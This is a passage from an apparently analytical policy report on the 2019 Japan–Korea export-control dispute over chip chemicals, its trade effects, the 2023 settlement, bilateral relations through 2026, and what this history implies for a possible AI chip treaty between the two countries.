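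The controls quickly hurt Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride. Stella Chemifa's sales fell by 21 percent and its operating profit by 88 percent in the third quarter of 2019 compared with a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* The newspaper thought these losses had helped persuade the Japanese government to approve exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride. The American company DuPont announced plans to make photoresist in Korea, and the Japanese press worried that other companies would follow.

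The losses continued after the first shock. Makioka and Zhang find that combined sales at four Japanese makers of chip chemicals fell by 2.6 percent in 2019, 2.3 percent in 2020 and 10.3 percent in 2021. But average sales at the companies' Korean subsidiaries were 55.7 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and the subsidiaries' capital spending doubled in 2019. Makioka and Zhang acknowledge that four companies without a comparison group are weak evidence, but the results do suggest that chemical production in Japan suffered more than the Japanese companies themselves did.

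*Impact of Tighter Controls on Japanese Chemical Exports to Korea* (Hosoe, 2019) estimated only small losses for the two economies as a whole. It used a model of world trade to simulate a 50 percent tax on all Japanese chemical exports to Korea. In the simulation, Korean electronics output fell by only 0.14 percent, and the loss to consumers was about 0.0015 percent of GDP in Korea and 0.0003 percent in Japan. The 50 percent is an assumption, because Hosoe wrote in August 2019, before there were any data. The model also treats chemicals as one broad and fairly replaceable product, whereas a chip factory cannot print circuits at all without the right photoresist.

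*The other trade war* (Balistreri and Shin, 2022) uses real trade figures and includes the Korean boycott of Japanese goods. It estimates a welfare loss of $1.0 billion (0.144 percent) for Korea and $346 million (0.013 percent) for Japan. Part of Korea's loss came from the boycott, which was Korean shoppers' own decision.

In a June 2020 survey of 302 Korean companies that traded with Japan, 84 percent reported no damage from the controls, according to Asia Economy's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions*. But in an earlier survey, taken just after Japan acted, two-thirds of companies said their trust in Japanese business partners had weakened.

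### What Korea still needs from Japan

The most recent import figures are for 2024. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts Japan's share of Korea's photoresist imports at 65.4 percent that year, down from 93.2 percent in 2018. The table also includes Kim's figures for hydrogen fluoride and the trade association's figures for polyimide, both much older.

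| Material | Before the controls | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.2% (2018) | 65.4% (2024) |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% (January 2018–June 2019) | 10.9% (July 2019–December 2020) |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Above 90% | Above 90% (mid-2020) |

SemiMedia, a trade news site, also reports that Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024. It gives no source for its numbers, so they are only a rough guide. Makioka and Zhang put 2018 imports from Japan alone at about $73 million, so the $160 million probably covers imports from all countries. If so, the fall supports Kim's view that Korean production replaced much of what Korea used to import.

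The fall in photoresist imports from Japan probably overstates how independent Korea has become. Customs officers record where a product was made, not who owns the factory. Resist from JSR's Belgian venture counts as Belgian, and resist that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has made in Korea since 2021 does not count as an import. Korean firms have made real progress with resist for older printing methods, but Japanese firms still hold nearly the whole market for EUV resist, and Mizuho Bank's figures show no loss of share between 2019 and 2021.

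Korea also relies on Japan for other chipmaking materials and equipment. SemiMedia reports that Korean firms now make the liquid form of hydrogen fluoride but that Japanese firms still dominate the dry form, which the most advanced chips need. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025), citing the news site ZDNet, reports that SK hynix's production of high-bandwidth memory relies on materials and equipment that Japanese firms largely monopolise. Despite fifteen years of interest in buying Korean equipment, Korean firms' share of the country's chipmaking equipment supply has not grown. It was 22 percent in 2011, and industry sources told Electronic Times in September 2026 that it was still about 20 percent.

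Japan's leverage in 2019 was therefore narrower than the press figures implied, and the controls reduced it. A Korean chipmaker that has tested and adopted local hydrogen fluoride has little to fear from a second Japanese rule on the chemical. But Korean chipmakers still have almost no alternative to Japanese suppliers for EUV resist. METI controls less of that supply than Japan's market share suggests, because some of the resist is made outside Japan, though the ministry can still require licences for the technology those plants use.

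A member of Korea's National Assembly who feared that Japan would misuse an AI treaty would have the strongest case on EUV resist and a few other advanced inputs. Negotiators could deal with that fear directly, for example by guaranteeing supplies for permitted uses. Members of Japan's Diet can draw a different lesson from the same trade figures, which is that Japanese exporters could permanently lose customers if Japan again used export licences to press an unrelated claim.

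## How the two governments undid the measures in 2023

Most of the 2019 measures were still in force when Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who wanted better relations with Japan, became Korea's president in May 2022. The two governments removed them between March and July 2023, with Korea usually moving first.

| Date in 2023 | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Announces compensation plan and pauses WTO case | Agrees to talks on export controls |
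| 16 March | Decides to withdraw WTO complaint | Decides to restore bulk licences for the three materials |
| 21 March | Ends its suspended threat to leave GSOMIA | |
| 23 March | Withdraws complaint and begins restoring Japan to its white list | Restores bulk licences |
| 24 April | Restores Japan to its white list | |
| 28 April | | Opens public comment on restoring Korea |
| 27 June | | Cabinet approves restoring Korea |
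| 21 July | | Restores Korea to Group A |

### The compensation plan

Yoon's government first addressed the forced labour dispute. On 6 March, Foreign Minister Park Jin announced that a Korean public foundation would use money from Korean companies to pay the 15 plaintiffs who had won their cases against Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2018. Lee reports in *Korea's solution to forced labor issue draws backlash from victims* that the donors would include the steelmaker POSCO, which had benefited from the funds Japan provided under the 1965 agreement. Plaintiffs with cases still in court would also qualify if they won.

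The two Japanese companies did not have to pay anything. In January, Korea had proposed that Japanese firms make voluntary donations, but Tokyo refused because a donation might look like compliance with the Korean ruling. *The Return of Shuttle Diplomacy* (Lee and Lim, 2023) reports that business groups in the two countries instead created separate funds for youth exchanges and joint research, worth $1.5 million each. Park said the glass was "more than half full" and hoped Japan would fill the rest.

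All three surviving plaintiffs at first refused the money. Their lawyers argued that a third party could not extinguish a claim by paying it against the creditor's wishes, as Nam reports in *Backlash over forced labor compensation hits Yoon ahead of Japan summit*. If the courts agreed, the plaintiffs could still pursue the companies' assets. In June one survivor accepted payment and dropped a request to sell off Japanese assets, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Forced labor survivor withdraws motion for liquidation of Japanese assets* (2023).

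Reporters in Tokyo asked whether a later Korean government could reverse the plan. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida declined to discuss "a hypothetical question". At their summit on 16 March, Yoon tried to remove one worry by saying Korea had no plans to seek reimbursement from Japan.

### Back to bulk licences

On the day Park announced the compensation plan, the two trade ministries announced talks on export controls and Korea paused its WTO case. Lee and Lim write that Korea announced its intention to withdraw the complaint that day. However, in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Holds Consultations on Korea-Japan Export Controls*, MOTIE official Kang Gam-chan called the step "not a withdrawal but a temporary pause" and said the case could resume if the talks failed. Korea gave up little by pausing, because the two governments were still discussing who should sit on the panel 31 months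 after the WTO had set it up.

Japanese ministers denied any link between export controls and forced labour. Kishida called the controls a "separate issue" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Prime Minister regarding the Issue of Former Civilian Workers*, 2023). The next day, METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said they were "completely unrelated" (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). He said Korea's pause of the WTO case had made the talks possible.

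The wording of the 6 March announcement makes this hard to accept. Kishida said the two sides had agreed to hold talks "in order to restore the pre-July 2019 status quo". A reporter told Nishimura that this sounded as if the governments had already chosen the outcome. Nishimura denied it and said Japan would decide for itself after examining how well Korea's controls worked.

Nine days later, on 16 March, Japan announced after three days of talks that it would restore bulk licences for the three materials. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) gave two reasons: Korea "has improved its initiatives and effectiveness" in export control, and METI had "confirmed that the Korean side will announce the withdrawal of its complaint".

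METI credited Korea with a stronger licensing authority and better rules, but did not say what had changed since June 2020, when MOTIE believed it had dealt with Japan's stated complaints. METI may have wanted to see the new system work for longer. Nishimura said his officials had drawn on the record of individual licences granted since 2019. The need to build up that record could justify a wait of almost three years, but it does not explain why the wait ended ten days after the compensation plan.

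The two governments timed their moves to coincide on 23 March 2023. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) restored the bulk licences and let exporters apply to METI's regional offices again, while Korea completed the withdrawal of its WTO complaint. Neither government had to act first and hope that the other would follow, much as when two states exchange instruments of ratification.

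The two governments still described the result differently. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), said Korea withdrew its WTO complaint "in return". Nishimura told reporters on 17 March that the controls "have not been lifted", according to METI's transcript, and that the ministry had only revised how it applied them. Exporters did still need a licence, as they had before July 2019, but Japan had stopped treating sales of these materials to Korea as a special case, as Korea had asked.

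### The white lists

Restoring the white lists took longer, and this time Korea acted without waiting for Japan. On 21 March, Yoon told his cabinet that he would "preemptively" order the change. *South Korea's Yoon says Japan will return to trade 'white list'* (Shin and Choi, 2023) quotes him as saying, "I'm sure Japan will respond if South Korea first starts removing the obstacles." His foreign ministry also confirmed that GSOMIA was fully back in force. Japan had never suspended its part in the agreement, so it had no matching step to take.

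Korea's trade minister expected the white-list procedure to take about two months, and Yoon asked for it to go faster (The Korea Times, *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan*, 2023). It took one month, and on 24 April MOTIE moved Japan out of the lower tier it had created for Japan alone in 2019.

Japan had not promised a date for Korea's return. Nishimura said in March that it depended on Korea's "further efforts", and that METI still had to check controls on goods other than the three materials. In April, officials from the two ministries talked for 38 hours over eight days, and the Japanese side visited the Korean office that runs the controls. By then METI said it had told Korea which problems to address, something it had not done publicly in 2020.

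On 25 April, a day after Korea restored Japan to its white list, Nishimura said that Japan had reached no conclusion about restoring Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan on South Korea's White List Return*, citing the Kyodo news agency, reports that he also raised Korea's response to the planned release of water from the Fukushima nuclear plant and its restrictions on Japanese food. The newspaper quotes him in translation as wanting to "proceed in parallel" with resolving these concerns, though it is not clear that he meant this as a condition. Neither matter concerns export licensing, so Korean officials could reasonably have worried that Japan was mixing its disputes again.

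If Nishimura did mean it as a condition, Japan soon dropped it. On 28 April, METI's *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023) said the ministry had found Korea's efforts as effective as Japan's. Some people who commented over the next 34 days disagreed. They feared that buyers in Korea would smuggle goods to third countries, thought METI's checks inadequate, or wanted Korea to settle other disputes first. According to METI's transcript of Nishimura's press conference on 27 June, the ministry replied that its checks had answered the first two objections and that other disputes were a separate matter. The cabinet approved Korea's return that day, and it took effect on 21 July, 88 days after Korea restored Japan.

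Exporters to Korea could now use Japan's simplest bulk licence, and METI no longer applied catch-all controls to their sales. According to The Nation's *Japan restores South Korea to export 'whitelist' after 4 years* (2023), a Korea Herald reprint, the time needed for exports of strategic goods was expected to fall from two or three months to about a week. Large companies probably gained less, because most already held a stricter bulk licence.

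### Decisions without a parliamentary vote

Ministers and officials took all these steps under powers they already had, without a vote in the Diet or the National Assembly. MOTIE changed Korea's white list by public notice. METI restored the bulk licences by circular, and the Japanese cabinet restored Korea to Group A by an order under the foreign trade law.

The Assembly would probably have refused, because the opposition Democratic Party held a large majority there. The party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, called the compensation plan "the biggest humiliation and stain in diplomatic history". On 13 March the party passed a resolution in the foreign affairs committee urging the government to withdraw the plan and Japan to apologise. The ruling People Power Party boycotted the meeting and called the resolution invalid, as The Asia Business Daily reports in *Democrats Accuse Foreign Affairs Committee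 of Illegal Operation*.

The government announced the plan without a law to back it. Two days later, a senior member of the ruling party proposed talks on a special compensation law, according to The Korea Times' *Ruling party proposes discussion on special bill to compensate forced labor victims* (2023). At the end of March, after Korea had withdrawn its WTO complaint, 82 lawmakers asked for a parliamentary investigation into the settlement, including that withdrawal and Japan's return to the white list (The Asia Business Daily, *Opposition's Full-Scale Attack on Humiliating Pro-Japan Diplomacy*).

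A treaty would have given this Assembly majority a veto. Its conditions concerned Japanese conduct, mainly an apology and payment from the companies. An Assembly like that of 2023 might therefore delay an AI treaty because of the forced labour dispute, even if it had no objection to the text and the Diet had already approved it.

### Who gave up more

The opposition mainly complained that Korea had conceded first and received less. On the day of the summit, a Democratic Party spokesperson said, "We've got nothing and given everything" (The Korea Times, *Opposition party denounces Yoon-Kishida summit as 'shameful submission to Japan'*, 2023). Japan had not apologised for the trade measures. On forced labour, Kishida had only confirmed the position of earlier cabinets, including a 1998 declaration that expressed remorse for colonial rule.

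Many Koreans agreed with the opposition. In a Gallup Korea poll cited by Lee and Lim, 59 percent opposed the compensation plan and 35 percent supported it, while 64 percent saw no need to hurry to mend relations unless Japan changed its attitude to history. The plan was more popular in Japan, where 55 percent of respondents to an Asahi Shimbun survey viewed it positively and 28 percent disapproved. One opposition member told the Assembly's foreign affairs committee that Yoon's falling ratings and Kishida's rising ones proved Korea had lost, according to Asia News Network's *No mention of 'comfort women', Dokdo at S.Korea-Japan summit* (2023). Ratings are a poor measure of what each country received, but they show which leader took the political risk.

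Yoon's supporters could reply that the trade measures ended. Yoon said the relationship was not "zero-sum" and that Korean manufacturing and Japanese materials would together make supply chains more stable. In a March survey, nearly 64 percent of Korean trading firms expected the summit to help business. The Korean Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that Korean exports to Japan could rise by $2.69 billion. This estimate is less convincing because it assumes a return to the export levels of 2017 and 2018, but Japan had restricted its own exports, not Korea's.

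On trade alone, the bargain looks fairly even. Korea gave up a stalled complaint and regained easier access to materials, one of which its chipmakers now needed much less. Each country also restored the other to its white list, Korea almost three months before Japan, although Japan had been the first to remove the other in 2019.

The opposition had a much better case on forced labour. Korean donors were going to pay what Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to pay, and Korea's trade gains only returned it to where it had been before July 2019. The bargain looks even worse for Yoon given Japan's official position that the export rules had nothing to do with forced labour. If that is true, Japan gave Korea no trade concession in return for the compensation plan.

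Assembly members who remember 2023 this way have a reason to want Japan to commit first next time, or at least on the same day. This is better evidence for conditional approval than the earlier treaties provide, since their opponents in Korea mostly wanted no agreement at all. The evidence is still indirect, because the Democratic Party disliked the terms as well as the order in which the two governments acted.

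### What the governments left open

The two governments settled the dispute without agreeing on why Japan had imposed the controls in 2019. Korea's foreign ministry still called them retaliation a week after Japan agreed to relax them, while Japanese ministers still called them a security measure. The withdrawal of DS590 left the legality of the controls undecided.

Japan did not rule out restricting exports to Korea again. On 7 July, METI and MOTIE officials signed a memorandum of cooperation by video. According to METI's summary, the ministries will hold regular talks and try to improve their controls. If either discovers an "inappropriate situation", they will meet "without delay" and take any action needed, which may include changing their export rules. The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan sign agreement on export control policy cooperation* (2023) dates the signing to 11 July and reports that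 the talks will take place twice a year.

The memorandum addresses the lapse in talks before 2019, since Korean officials would have a regular meeting at which to ask what was wrong. But METI's summary mentions no minimum notice before a rule changes, no duty to share the evidence and no outside body to settle a disagreement. METI could still put Korean buyers back under individual licences by issuing another circular.

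## Cooperation and remaining suspicion, mid-2023 to December 2026

Both leaders who settled the dispute have left office. Fumio Kishida stepped down as Japan's prime minister in October 2024. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law that December, and Korea's Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Their successors have kept the settlement, although Yoon's had attacked it as opposition leader. But most of what the two governments have agreed since 2023 commits them only to hold talks or make efforts.

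### Camp David and the Indo-Pacific agreement

On 18 August 2023, four weeks after Korea returned to Group A, Kishida and Yoon met President Joe Biden at Camp David. The three leaders promised to consult each other quickly about shared threats, with a disclaimer that this promise created no legal rights or obligations. They also agreed to pilot an early warning system in which officials would tell each other about likely supply disruptions.

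According to METI, the three governments followed up with a May 2024 meeting on enforcing export controls and a meeting of their commerce and industry ministers that June. Japan had complained before 2019 that it could not get this kind of contact with Korean officials. Early warnings help when an earthquake or a Chinese export ban disrupts supply, but they offer little protection if one of the three governments restricts its own exports.

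The supply-chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), an American-led group of 14 countries, is binding. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2023, and only five members had to complete their procedures for it to take effect. Japan, the United States, India, Singapore and Fiji were the first five, and the agreement took effect for them on 24 February 2024 and for Korea on 17 April.

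Neither country seems to have waited for the other. Japan committed first, and Korea followed less than two months later. The Diet sat for only about four of the roughly ten weeks between the signing and the fifth acceptance, so Japan's cabinet may have accepted the agreement without a Diet vote. If so, the agreement is a precedent for action by governments more than by parliaments.

The agreement also gave Japan and Korea little reason to wait before ratifying. It could take effect without either country, and its obligations are light. A member facing a shortage can call an emergency meeting, normally within 15 days, but no court hears complaints if another member restricts exports. Each member also keeps the right to take measures it considers necessary for its own security, the justification Japan gave for its licence change in 2019.

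### The LINE Yahoo dispute

Korean suspicion of Japan returned in spring 2024 over LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app. A Japanese subsidiary of the Korean internet company Naver created it. Its operator, LY Corporation (often called LINE Yahoo), belongs mostly to a holding company that Naver and Japan's SoftBank own equally. In late 2023 LY disclosed that attackers had reached its systems through a contractor of Naver's cloud business and exposed around half a million records. In March and April 2024, Japan's communications ministry told LY to improve its security and review its capital ties with Naver.

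Many Koreans took the request about capital ties as pressure on Naver to sell its stake. As in 2019, Japan had a real security problem but wanted a remedy that seemed to go beyond it, since LY could separate its network from Naver's without changing its shareholders. The ministry replied that LY could hardly supervise a contractor strictly when the contractor's parent company part-owned LY. This was reasonable, but it did not convince Lee Jae Myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party. He compared the Japanese minister in charge to the minister's ancestor Ito Hirobumi, Japan's first resident-general in Korea.

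The governments handled this dispute much better than the one in 2019, and neither restricted trade or threatened an unrelated agreement. When Yoon and Kishida met in Seoul on 26 May, Yoon said he did not take the guidance as an order to sell and wanted to keep the matter separate from diplomacy. Kishida described the guidance as a request to review how LY managed security. In July, LY told the ministry that its owners did not plan to change their shares in the short term, but that it would end its reliance on Naver's systems. The ministry accepted the answer.

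### Lee keeps the 2023 settlement

Lee won the presidential election of June 2025. His party held a majority in the National Assembly, so he could have tried to reverse the forced-labour compensation plan that he had called a humiliation. That August, shortly before his first visit to Tokyo as president, he told the Yomiuri Shimbun that it would be undesirable to overturn earlier governments' agreements with Japan on forced labour and the comfort women. He said that Koreans found the agreements hard to accept, but that they were promises between states.

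This is the best evidence that the reconciliation did not depend on Yoon. It is also a partial answer to Kono's 2019 complaint that a change in Korea's domestic circumstances could undo any agreement. Lee also had practical reasons to avoid a quarrel with Japan, which would have been expensive while President Donald Trump's tariffs were hurting both countries.

Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, was another possible source of trouble because as a minister she had often visited Yasukuni, a Tokyo shrine that honours convicted war criminals among Japan's war dead. But Japan Today's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearization goal, closer defense ties*, a Reuters report from June 2026, describes her and Lee as continuing the policy of closer relations that began in 2022.

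### The meetings of 2026

Lee and Takaichi first met in Gyeongju, Korea, in October 2025. In January 2026 Takaichi hosted Lee in her home town of Nara and called the visit a sign of "friendship and trust", according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi’s Remarks at the Joint Press Occasion with President Lee* (2026). She visited his home town of Andong on 19 May, and they met again in Manila on 17 November. Officials are arranging for Lee to visit Japan again in January 2027, perhaps at a hot spring resort, according to The Korea Times' *Japan to host South Korean president in January* (2026).

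The meetings and documents since Camp David differ a good deal in what they oblige the governments to do:

| Date | Meeting or text | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Camp David | Consultation and early warning pilots | Statement of intent |
| February and April 2024 | IPEF supply-chain agreement | Emergency meetings and cooperation | Binding, but without a court |
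| March 2026 | Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement | Effort to avoid unnecessary restrictions | Apparently not binding |
| May 2026 | Joint release after Andong | Ministries "will jointly explore" actions | Statement of intent |
| September 2026 | Economic security dialogue | Exchange of views | None |
| November 2026 | Manila summit | Pledge of deeper cooperation | Statement of intent |

The March arrangement is the most relevant to a repeat of 2019. METI signed it with Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (MOTIR), known as MOTIE until a 2025 reorganisation. According to METI's fact sheet, *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement* (2026), both sides "will endeavor to minimize unnecessary restrictions" on trade that affect supply chains. Either side can comment on a restriction and request consultations. If supplies break down, either can call an emergency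 meeting, to be held within five days unless there is a valid reason for delay.

The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue* describes a stronger promise, in which the two sides agreed to refrain from actions that could harm each other's supply chains and to consult in advance if such actions became necessary. METI's fact sheet includes no duty to consult beforehand. It also calls the two sides "participants" in an "arrangement". Governments usually choose these words, rather than the "parties" normally found in treaties, when they do not want a text to bind them.

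The difference would have mattered in July 2019, when METI's new rule took effect the day after Korea asked for consultations. Under the March arrangement, Korea could have expected an emergency meeting by 8 July. That was four days before the briefing it received, but still after the rule took effect. Japan could also have argued that supplies had not broken down, or that its restriction was necessary.

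METI does not list chips among the areas of cooperation, which are mainly critical minerals, natural resources and responses to global trade problems. The first meeting to implement the arrangement took place in Tokyo on 2 September 2026. It covered minerals, liquefied natural gas (LNG), oil and the European Union's carbon border rules, according to *한일 공급망 파트너십 첫 이행회의…핵심광물·LNG 협력 강화* (박, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Financial News.

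Energy also dominated the Andong summit, because conflict in the Middle East had disrupted supplies. In the South Korean presidential office's *Joint Press Statement by President Lee Jae Myung* (2026), Lee said the two countries would expand supply-chain cooperation and work more closely on LNG and crude oil. Their trade ministries then promised to explore ways to help each other in an emergency. METI's *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026) mentions refraining from "unnecessary export restrictions" only for crude oil and petroleum products, not for photoresist.

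Lee's economic security secretary and a senior official from Japan's National Security Secretariat also discussed developing and protecting AI and chip technology at the fifth economic security dialogue in Tokyo on 1 September. They discussed possible cooperation and agreed to hold the next session in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026).

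On 23 October, Lee told visiting Japanese business leaders that cooperation was "essential in supply chains for advanced industries" (The Korea Herald, *Lee calls for closer S. Korea-Japan supply chain cooperation*, 2026). The two countries' main business federations agreed the same day to work together more on AI, chips and energy, according to the Korean business newspaper 이데일리 (*한일 경제계, CPTPP 가입 지지…AI·반도체·에너지 협력 확대*, 2026). In Manila, Lee and Takaichi repeated that their countries were important partners in supply chains and energy security, according to Yi (*Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks*, 2026).

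This contact has some value because an official in Seoul with a complaint now has several counterparts to call. Japan and Korea have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. But none of these texts gives Korea a legal guarantee against another sudden licence change.

### Friendlier publics, but little trust

At the Manila summit, Lee told Takaichi that favourable feeling between the two peoples had reached a record high, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee, Takaichi hold summit amid record goodwill* (2026). Polls mostly support him, although Japanese respondents' answers vary a lot depending on the question.

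| Poll in 2026 | Question | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yomiuri and Hankook Ilbo newspapers, June | Relations are good | 66% | 59% |
| Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, July | Favour an EU-style economic community | 69.8% | 59.8% |
| East Asia Institute and International House of Japan, July | Favourable view of the other country | 54.3% | 35.3% |
| Japanese Cabinet Office, November | Feel close to Korea | – | 61.8% |

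In June 2026, 66 percent of respondents in Korea and 59 percent in Japan called relations good, the highest figures since 2010, according to 서울신문's *한일관계 좋다” 응답 역대 최고…韓 66%·日 59%* (2026). A year earlier, 55.2 percent of Koreans had called relations good, the first majority in that survey since it began in 1995, according to The Korea Times' *More than half of Koreans say Korea-Japan ties are good* (2025). In a Cabinet Office survey of 1,424 people in Japan, 62 percent felt close to Korea, up 7.1 percentage points in a year, according to 김's *일본인 62% "한국에 친근감" 역대 최고⋯86% 중국엔 냉랭* (2026).

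The poll by the East Asia Institute, a Seoul think tank, and the International House of Japan, a Tokyo foundation, is the most useful because it also asked about trust. It surveyed 1,547 people in Korea and 1,552 in Japan online. Korean opinion has changed greatly since the dispute. Only 12.3 percent of Koreans viewed Japan favourably in 2020, according to *한국인 절반 넘게 “일본 좋다”…13년 만에 최고치* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. About 34 percent still thought the two countries must settle their history before cooperating, while 42 percent thought cooperation would gradually help to settle it.

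Japanese respondents were less friendly, and more of them had an unfavourable impression of Korea (44.1 percent) than a favourable one. Only 24.5 percent considered Korea a trustworthy partner, while 50.2 percent considered it untrustworthy, according to the International House of Japan's *Favorable Views Toward South Korea Have Improved, but Trust Remains Low* (2026). A Diet member who wanted Korea to commit first to an AI treaty could expect some public sympathy.

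The same respondents also distrusted the United States, Japan's main ally, though somewhat less than they distrusted Korea. 34.7 percent called it trustworthy and 47.0 percent did not, yet Japan still ratifies agreements with Washington. 57 percent of the Japanese respondents thought relations with Korea were important to Japan, and only 17.6 percent wanted to settle history fully before cooperating. Many people evidently want to work with a country they don't trust much. None of these published results concerns a treaty or which country should ratify it first.

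Opinion on economic cooperation is even harder to pin down. In the July survey by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which had 500 respondents in each country, clear majorities favoured an economic community like the European Union (Jhoo, 2026, *70% of Koreans back pursuing EU-style economic community with Japan*). In the International House of Japan's results, only 31.4 percent of Japanese respondents chose closer ties through a trade pact or an economic community, while 23.3 percent thought the present level was about right and 32.3 percent were unsure. The chamber has promoted an economic community for some time, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how many Japanese people actively want one.

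The current good relations between Japan and Korea also depend on outside pressure. China has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals to Japan since Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, and Japan and Korea both need fuel from an unstable Middle East. This fits Victor Cha's theory of quasi-allies, which also implies that relations could weaken if only one of the two countries came to feel safer.

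### What could revive suspicion

Forced-labour cases remain the most likely source of trouble, because Lee's promise does not bind Korean judges. From December 2023, Korea's Supreme Court upheld a series of further rulings against Japanese companies. The Korean foundation offered to pay these plaintiffs too, but it needed more donations and could not make every plaintiff accept. In February 2024 one plaintiff's side collected 60 million won that the Japanese engineering company Hitachi Zosen had deposited with a Korean court to prevent the seizure of its assets. This seems to have been the first time a plaintiff in these cases received a Japanese company's money, and Japan protested. The sum was small, but a court-ordered sale of a larger company's shares would put Lee and Takaichi under much greater pressure.

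The governments have looked for historical issues that are easier to work on. At Andong they agreed on procedures for DNA tests on remains from Chosei, an undersea coal mine in Japan where a flood in 1942 killed 183 workers, most of them Korean. Lee called the agreement "a small but meaningful first step". It does not address who should pay compensation.

The disputed islands can disrupt cooperation even when the leaders get on well. In the autumn of 2025, Japan withdrew an offer to refuel Korean display aircraft after one of them flew near the islands, and Korea postponed a joint search-and-rescue exercise. By June 2026, the two defence ministers had agreed to revive the drills, and Japan Today reports that they had also discussed an agreement to share fuel, food and ammunition. But Seoul had protested again in February 2026 over a Japanese government event about the islands, and 67.5 percent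 of Japanese respondents in the July poll considered the issue important.

Japan has also introduced new export rules that cover Korea. In April 2024, METI proposed licensing four more technologies, including quantum computers and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips. The rule took effect that September and applied to every destination. Since October 2025, METI has also been able to order exporters to seek a licence before selling unlisted goods to a Group A country if it suspects the goods will be diverted to military use elsewhere. Korea's return to the white list therefore no longer exempts it completely from catch-all controls.

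These rules are less provocative than those of 2019 because they treat Korea the same as Japan's other trusted partners. METI could still cause a dispute if it used its power to stop diversion mainly on sales to Korea, especially if it again withheld its evidence.

### Korea's bid to join the Pacific trade pact

Japan can veto Korea's entry to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) because every member must approve a newcomer. The trade pact's 12 members account for about 15 percent of world output. One fear in Seoul was that Japan would demand concessions first, especially an end to Korea's ban on seafood from Fukushima and nearby prefectures.

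Japan's Kyodo news agency reported in June 2026 that Korea planned to announce its CPTPP application at the end of the month, according to 이 (2026), *韓, 이달말 CPTPP 가입신청 발표 조율 중…수산물 규제는 별도*. Kyodo said Japan was likely to support Korea and to discuss the seafood restrictions separately.

Opposition inside Korea then stopped the application to join the CPTPP. On 21 September, farming, fishing and forestry groups formed a committee against it, fearing more imports and a loss of control over quarantine rules (Ko, 2026, *Farm, fisheries groups launch task force to oppose CPTPP entry*). On 8 October, Lee ordered his government not to apply in 2026 so that it could talk further with farmers and fishermen (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lee orders Korea not apply for CPTPP membership this year*).

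On 26 October, Lee said Korea was unlikely to complete negotiations to join the CPTPP before his term ends in June 2030. He still considered joining "unavoidable" for a country that depends on trade (Korea Pro, *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable*, 2026). The government's own estimates favour entry. They project annual losses of about 850 billion won for farming, fishing and forestry over the first 15 years, against gains of at least 6.3 trillion won for manufacturing (Yi, *Korea unlikely to join CPTPP by 2030*, 2026). Lee gave way to the sectors that expected losses, which were better organised than those that expected gains.

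Korea's delay over the CPTPP had little to do with waiting for Japan, even though Japan's consent was essential and the two countries had long disputed seafood from Fukushima. If the Assembly delayed a vote on an AI treaty, Japanese observers might similarly blame distrust of Japan when the real obstacle was opposition from a Korean industry that expected to lose money.

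## What proposed AI agreements would ask of both countries, and when one would wait for the other

Korean farmers opposed the CPTPP because they could estimate how much they would lose. Nobody can make that estimate for a treaty limiting AI chips, because governments have not negotiated one. The best available guides are a few political statements, a European convention that does not cover chips, and two proposals by researchers. The proposals are the most useful because they are specific enough to show what each country would give up and whether it would have more reason to fear its neighbour than any other country.

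### What the two governments have signed so far

Japan and Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, along with the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) describes it as an agreement to partner on secure and innovative technology supply chains. The declaration is political and not binding. All seven countries signed at one ceremony, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), so neither Japan nor Korea had to commit first.

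Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in June 2026, which officials from both countries attended, according to the Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* (2026). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories in total by August.

Pax Silica's purpose is nearly the opposite of limiting chips. The Korea Times linked its launch to President Trump's push for American "AI dominance" and to efforts to counter China's control of critical minerals. In June the State Department also published a separate statement in which nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Japan and South Korea will evidently sign a document about chips together when the United States invites them and they have to give up little, but that is little evidence of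 whether they would accept a treaty that would cost their companies money.

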